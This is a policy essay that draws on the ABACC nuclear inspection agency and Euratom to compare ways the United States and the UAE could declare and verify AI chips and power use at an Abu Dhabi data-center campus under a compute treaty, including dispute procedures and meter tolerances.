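Argentina and Brazil have shared a nuclear inspection agency since 1991. Both had been developing uranium enrichment, and neither had opened all its nuclear work to the IAEA. In July 1990 they asked their technical staff to write common accounting rules, so that a company would have the same duties in either country. In *Afternoon Session*, a talk published by the Institute for Science and International Security, Marco Marzo, an official of the shared agency, said the two countries exchanged lists of their facilities and nuclear material in January 1991 and began inspecting each other before signing a formal agreement.

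Brazil and Argentina founded the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) on 18 July 1991. Its governing commission has two members from each country. When Marzo spoke in the mid-1990s, an Argentine and a Brazilian took turns each year as its head, and every technical department had one officer of each nationality.

ABACC then had about 70 inspectors, half from each country. They were specialists with other jobs, and ABACC called them up when it needed them. Brazilians inspected Argentine plants and Argentines inspected Brazilian ones, usually in pairs, with one expert in nuclear material accounting and one in that type of plant. In 2009, Brazilian inspectors made 58 visits to Argentina and Argentine inspectors made 60 to Brazil, according to the news agency IPS.

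A four-party agreement signed in December 1991 connects Argentina, Brazil and ABACC to the IAEA. Under the *1991 Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil* (Centre for International Law, 1991), plant operators keep records, and each government sends ABACC reports based on them. ABACC keeps the central accounts, reports changes to the IAEA every month, and hands over its own inspection reports. The IAEA makes independent measurements and must reach its own conclusions.

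The agreement requires the two agencies to avoid duplicating work and to reach independent conclusions, and Marzo admitted that these aims conflict. Five or six inspectors sometimes crowded into a tiny laboratory that held a few kilograms of material. Still, the system allows inspections at sites that the American national-security exclusion would close. ABACC inspects an enrichment plant on a Brazilian naval base without advance notice, though material for submarine propulsion can come under special procedures.

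Euratom, the European nuclear community, gives its joint institution more power than ABACC has. ABACC works through the two governments, whereas Euratom deals directly with the companies that run the plants, as Marzo explained. The European Commission exercises the Community's exclusive authority over safeguards, according to a legislative summary on EU Monitor. IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement between Belgium, Denmark* (1973) also lists the Community as a party to the agreement with the IAEA, alongside its member states. Members of a joint body can have unequal duties. Britain and France, which had nuclear weapons, made separate agreements, NTI notes.

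Euratom and the IAEA found it difficult to share the work. In the 1990s, IAEA staff wrote that earlier arrangements for joint teams had taken more inspection effort than planned and caused unnecessary duplication. The two sides were still settling new arrangements in 2010 (IAEA, *Agreement Reached on Integrated Safeguards in European Union*, 2010).

An inspectorate modelled on Euratom would need authority to demand records directly from Oracle and Core42. The United States and the UAE have no common legal system that could grant that authority, so ABACC is the more realistic model. Because all the halls are on Emirati soil, an American–Emirati version would have to assign inspectors to the other country's companies, with Americans inspecting Core42 and Emiratis inspecting Oracle and OpenAI. OpenAI would probably resist Emirati inspection, since a senior Emirati official controls Core42's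 parent company.

A body for Abu Dhabi would also lack ABACC's reciprocity. In the mid-1990s ABACC covered 37 locations in Argentina and 30 in Brazil, so each country revealed roughly as much as it learned. If the Abu Dhabi body, in the United States, covered only Emirati companies' sites, it would inspect a gigawatt in the UAE and perhaps little more than Core42's 60 megawatts in New York.

The strongest argument against a joint body, though, is that outsiders would see only the combined account. ABACC helped two rivals watch each other, but Washington and Abu Dhabi are partners, and a joint body would let them settle a discrepancy before China or anyone else heard about it. The treaty could prevent this by requiring the body to pass on both governments' original reports, much as ABACC passes on its inspection reports. But that arrangement would be close to the split by layer, with an extra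 office added.

### When companies and sites change

If G42 were sold and became American, only its listed nationality would change under a joint body or an arrangement in which the UAE declares everything. Under a home-state rule, at least Core42's 125,000 chips would move to the American report, and the timing of the sale could leave them out of both countries' reports. G42's approval to receive chips expires on 6 April 2027, six days into a new quarter. If a sale closed that day, the UAE might leave Core42 out of the report due at the end of April because G42 was no longer Emirati, and the United States might leave it out because G42 hadn't been American on 31 March. To prevent this, the treaty would have to assign chips by the company's nationality on the counting date.

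It is also unclear what would make G42 an American company. The Trump administration took a "golden share" in US Steel as a condition of its sale to Nippon Steel (EnterpriseAM, *Will G42 become a US company?*, 2026). A similar share in G42 could give Washington a say in the company while its owners stayed Emirati. Under a home-state rule, the two governments could then dispute which of them must declare 125,000 chips. If duties were split by layer, they would dispute only who reports the chips' use, and the chip count would stay the same. An undisputed sale of G42 would improve the split, because the United States would take over reporting on use in halls where the UAE had been reporting both the chips and their use.

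In the earlier example, Core42 leases 100 megawatts to Microsoft for 18 months, here with 50,000 chips. Under a home-state rule, these chips would move from the UAE's report to the United States' report when the lease began, and back when it ended. The UAE might stop listing them on the day of the lease while the United States waited for Microsoft's next filing, leaving them in neither report. Under the agreement with ABACC, safeguards on nuclear material that leaves Argentina or Brazil end only when the receiving state has assumed responsibility for it. In the split by layer, the UAE could likewise go on reporting the hall's use until the United States had accepted the entry. Under the first and last arrangements, only the operator's name would need to change.

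Suppose the campus is dispersed, and the other 4 gigawatts become 80 sites of 50 megawatts, with American companies running 60 and Emirati companies 20. If the UAE alone reports, it could leave out any of the 80 without contradicting another government's declaration. A home-state rule would require the United States to report the 60 American-run sites, but not any that became empty. Splitting duties by layer would produce two reports on each of those 60 sites, so a dishonest government would be less likely to be caught hiding one of the 20 Emirati-run sites. Shipment reports and electricity records would be the main ways to find a hidden site.

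A joint body would at least have a manageable number of sites to inspect. In 1995, ABACC made 144 inspections of 67 locations, which took 683 inspector-days on site, or about 4.7 per inspection. At that rate, inspecting each of the 80 sites twice a year would take about 760 inspector-days. This is only a rough estimate, because a data hall may need more or less time than a nuclear plant. The UAE would still supply much of the list of sites, and the American members would know little about the ones their companies didn't use.

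### If only one state joins the treaty

The next table shows how many of the specimen's 445,000 chips would appear in the register if only one of the two governments joined the treaty. It assumes a home-state rule counts chips by operator.

| Arrangement | Only the United States has joined | Only the UAE has joined |
|---|---|---|
| UAE declares everything | None | 445,000 |
| Home states declare | 300,000 | 125,000 |
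| Split by layer | None, though Washington reports the use of 300,000 | 445,000, with the use of 125,000 |
| Joint body | None | None |

A home-state rule works best if the UAE stays out of the treaty. Even then, inspectors couldn't enter the halls to check the American figures unless the UAE agreed. If the United States stays out, the same rule would leave 300,000 American-run chips unreported on a member's territory, which is a much worse failure.

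The split by layer could include a fallback clause requiring a member state to report all the required information its own laws let it obtain if the other state is not a member. If only the United States had joined, it would report the 300,000 chips from company records, and the inspectorate would mark them as unverified. If only the UAE had joined, it would report whatever it could learn about American operators through their licences. The clause would not give inspectors access to a non-member, but it would stop American companies from using Abu Dhabi to escape an American limit, provided the treaty counted chips they ran abroad.

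Either government might be able to push the other to join the treaty. The United States could make access to chips depend on membership. The UAE has leverage because it is a large investor in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, as EnterpriseAM points out.

The United States and the UAE could form a joint body before both join the main treaty if they make a separate agreement with the inspectorate. In the mid-1990s, Argentina had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and Brazil had not, but the four-party agreement bound them both. A member could also leave the joint body later. *BREXATOM* (2019) examines Britain's notice that it would leave Euratom, after which Britain had to set up its own system of nuclear accounts. ABACC would be easier to leave because each country has kept a national authority that collects reports. The United States and the UAE should each keep one too.

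### When the reports disagree

Disagreement between the United States and the UAE can help expose errors only if someone can see it. If the UAE alone declared the campus, there would be no second report to compare, so inspectors would have to find any errors themselves. Home-state reports normally cover different chips, which leaves little to compare. In a joint body with two commissioners from each side, a dispute could end in deadlock or a private compromise.

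The split by layer produces comparable figures for every American-run hall. The procedure below is a proposal, partly modelled on the agreement with ABACC. That agreement sets a 30-day limit for routine reports, requires ABACC to clarify them on request, and allows a special inspection if its explanations are inadequate.

| Days after the quarter ends | Step | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | File both parts, sealed until both have arrived | The UAE and the United States |
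| 40 | Compare the parts and send queries | The inspectorate |
| 54 | Explain or correct differences beyond the tolerance | The UAE for chips and power; the United States for operators and use |
| 61 | Visit the hall if the answer is missing or inadequate | The inspectorate, admitted by the UAE |
| 90 | Tell all members about anything unresolved | The inspectorate |

Each question goes to one state. If the two governments disagree about which is an operator's home state, the UAE should answer until they settle it, because it knows where the hall is.

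For chips, the tolerance could be one 72-chip rack per hall, to allow for repairs around the counting date. That would suit a treaty with a threshold in the tens of thousands of chips. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, where six such chips could require a declaration, the two parts would have to match exactly, serial number by serial number.

Power needs a wider margin because meters have errors. If the submeter and OpenAI's own meter each have a typical error of 0.5 per cent, the difference between them has a typical error of about 0.7 per cent (0.5 × √2). A tolerance of 1.5 per cent would wrongly flag honest reports about 3 per cent of the time. Comparing the readings once a quarter in each of the 17 occupied halls would mean 68 comparisons and about two false alarms a year. In a 50-megawatt hall, the tolerance is 0.75 megawatts, enough to run about 375 chips.

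A cheat could stay just inside that limit in every hall and power more than 6,000 undeclared chips, so the inspectorate should also compare the totals. Independent errors partly cancel when added, so the equivalent tolerance for the total across 17 equal halls is 1.5 per cent divided by √17, or 0.36 per cent. On 850 megawatts, this is about 3 megawatts, enough to power about 1,500 chips. A fault common to all the meters would not cancel, which is one reason for inspectors to calibrate them.

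Suppose the UAE reports 25,000 chips in an OpenAI hall and the United States reports 25,576, a difference of exactly eight racks. The UAE has 14 days to answer, and might show that Khazna installed those racks the morning after the quarter ended. If so, the United States used the wrong date and must correct its check figure. If the UAE doesn't answer, the register should use the higher number until inspectors have counted the chips, so that delay never lowers the campus's recorded total.

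Some disputes will be about law, such as whether a golden share makes G42 American. The four-party agreement sends unsettled disputes to five arbitrators, but they cannot review a finding by the IAEA's board that the agency cannot verify the material. An AI treaty could similarly have arbitrators decide G42's nationality, with the inspectors' chip count standing until they rule.

### The order of preference

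Splitting the duties by layer would work best if both governments join the treaty, the treaty covers training as well as hardware, and American companies run most of the data halls. It also requires an inspectorate with its own access to the meters. Its main advantage is that the UAE's part is already a complete declaration of the hardware, so if the United States files late or leaves the treaty, the register still has what the first arrangement would have provided.

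If the treaty limited only the number of chips, the extra American report would probably not be worth the trouble, and the UAE should declare everything. The same would be true if Emirati companies came to run most of the capacity, because the UAE would then write both parts of most entries.

A joint body ranks third. It could move up if the two governments became more suspicious of each other, or if Washington accepted Emirati inspectors in comparable American data centres. Home-state reporting ranks last, even though it would record more chips than the other arrangements if the UAE refused to join. In that case, the fallback clause would provide much the same information, and the campus's place on the register would not depend on who owned G42.
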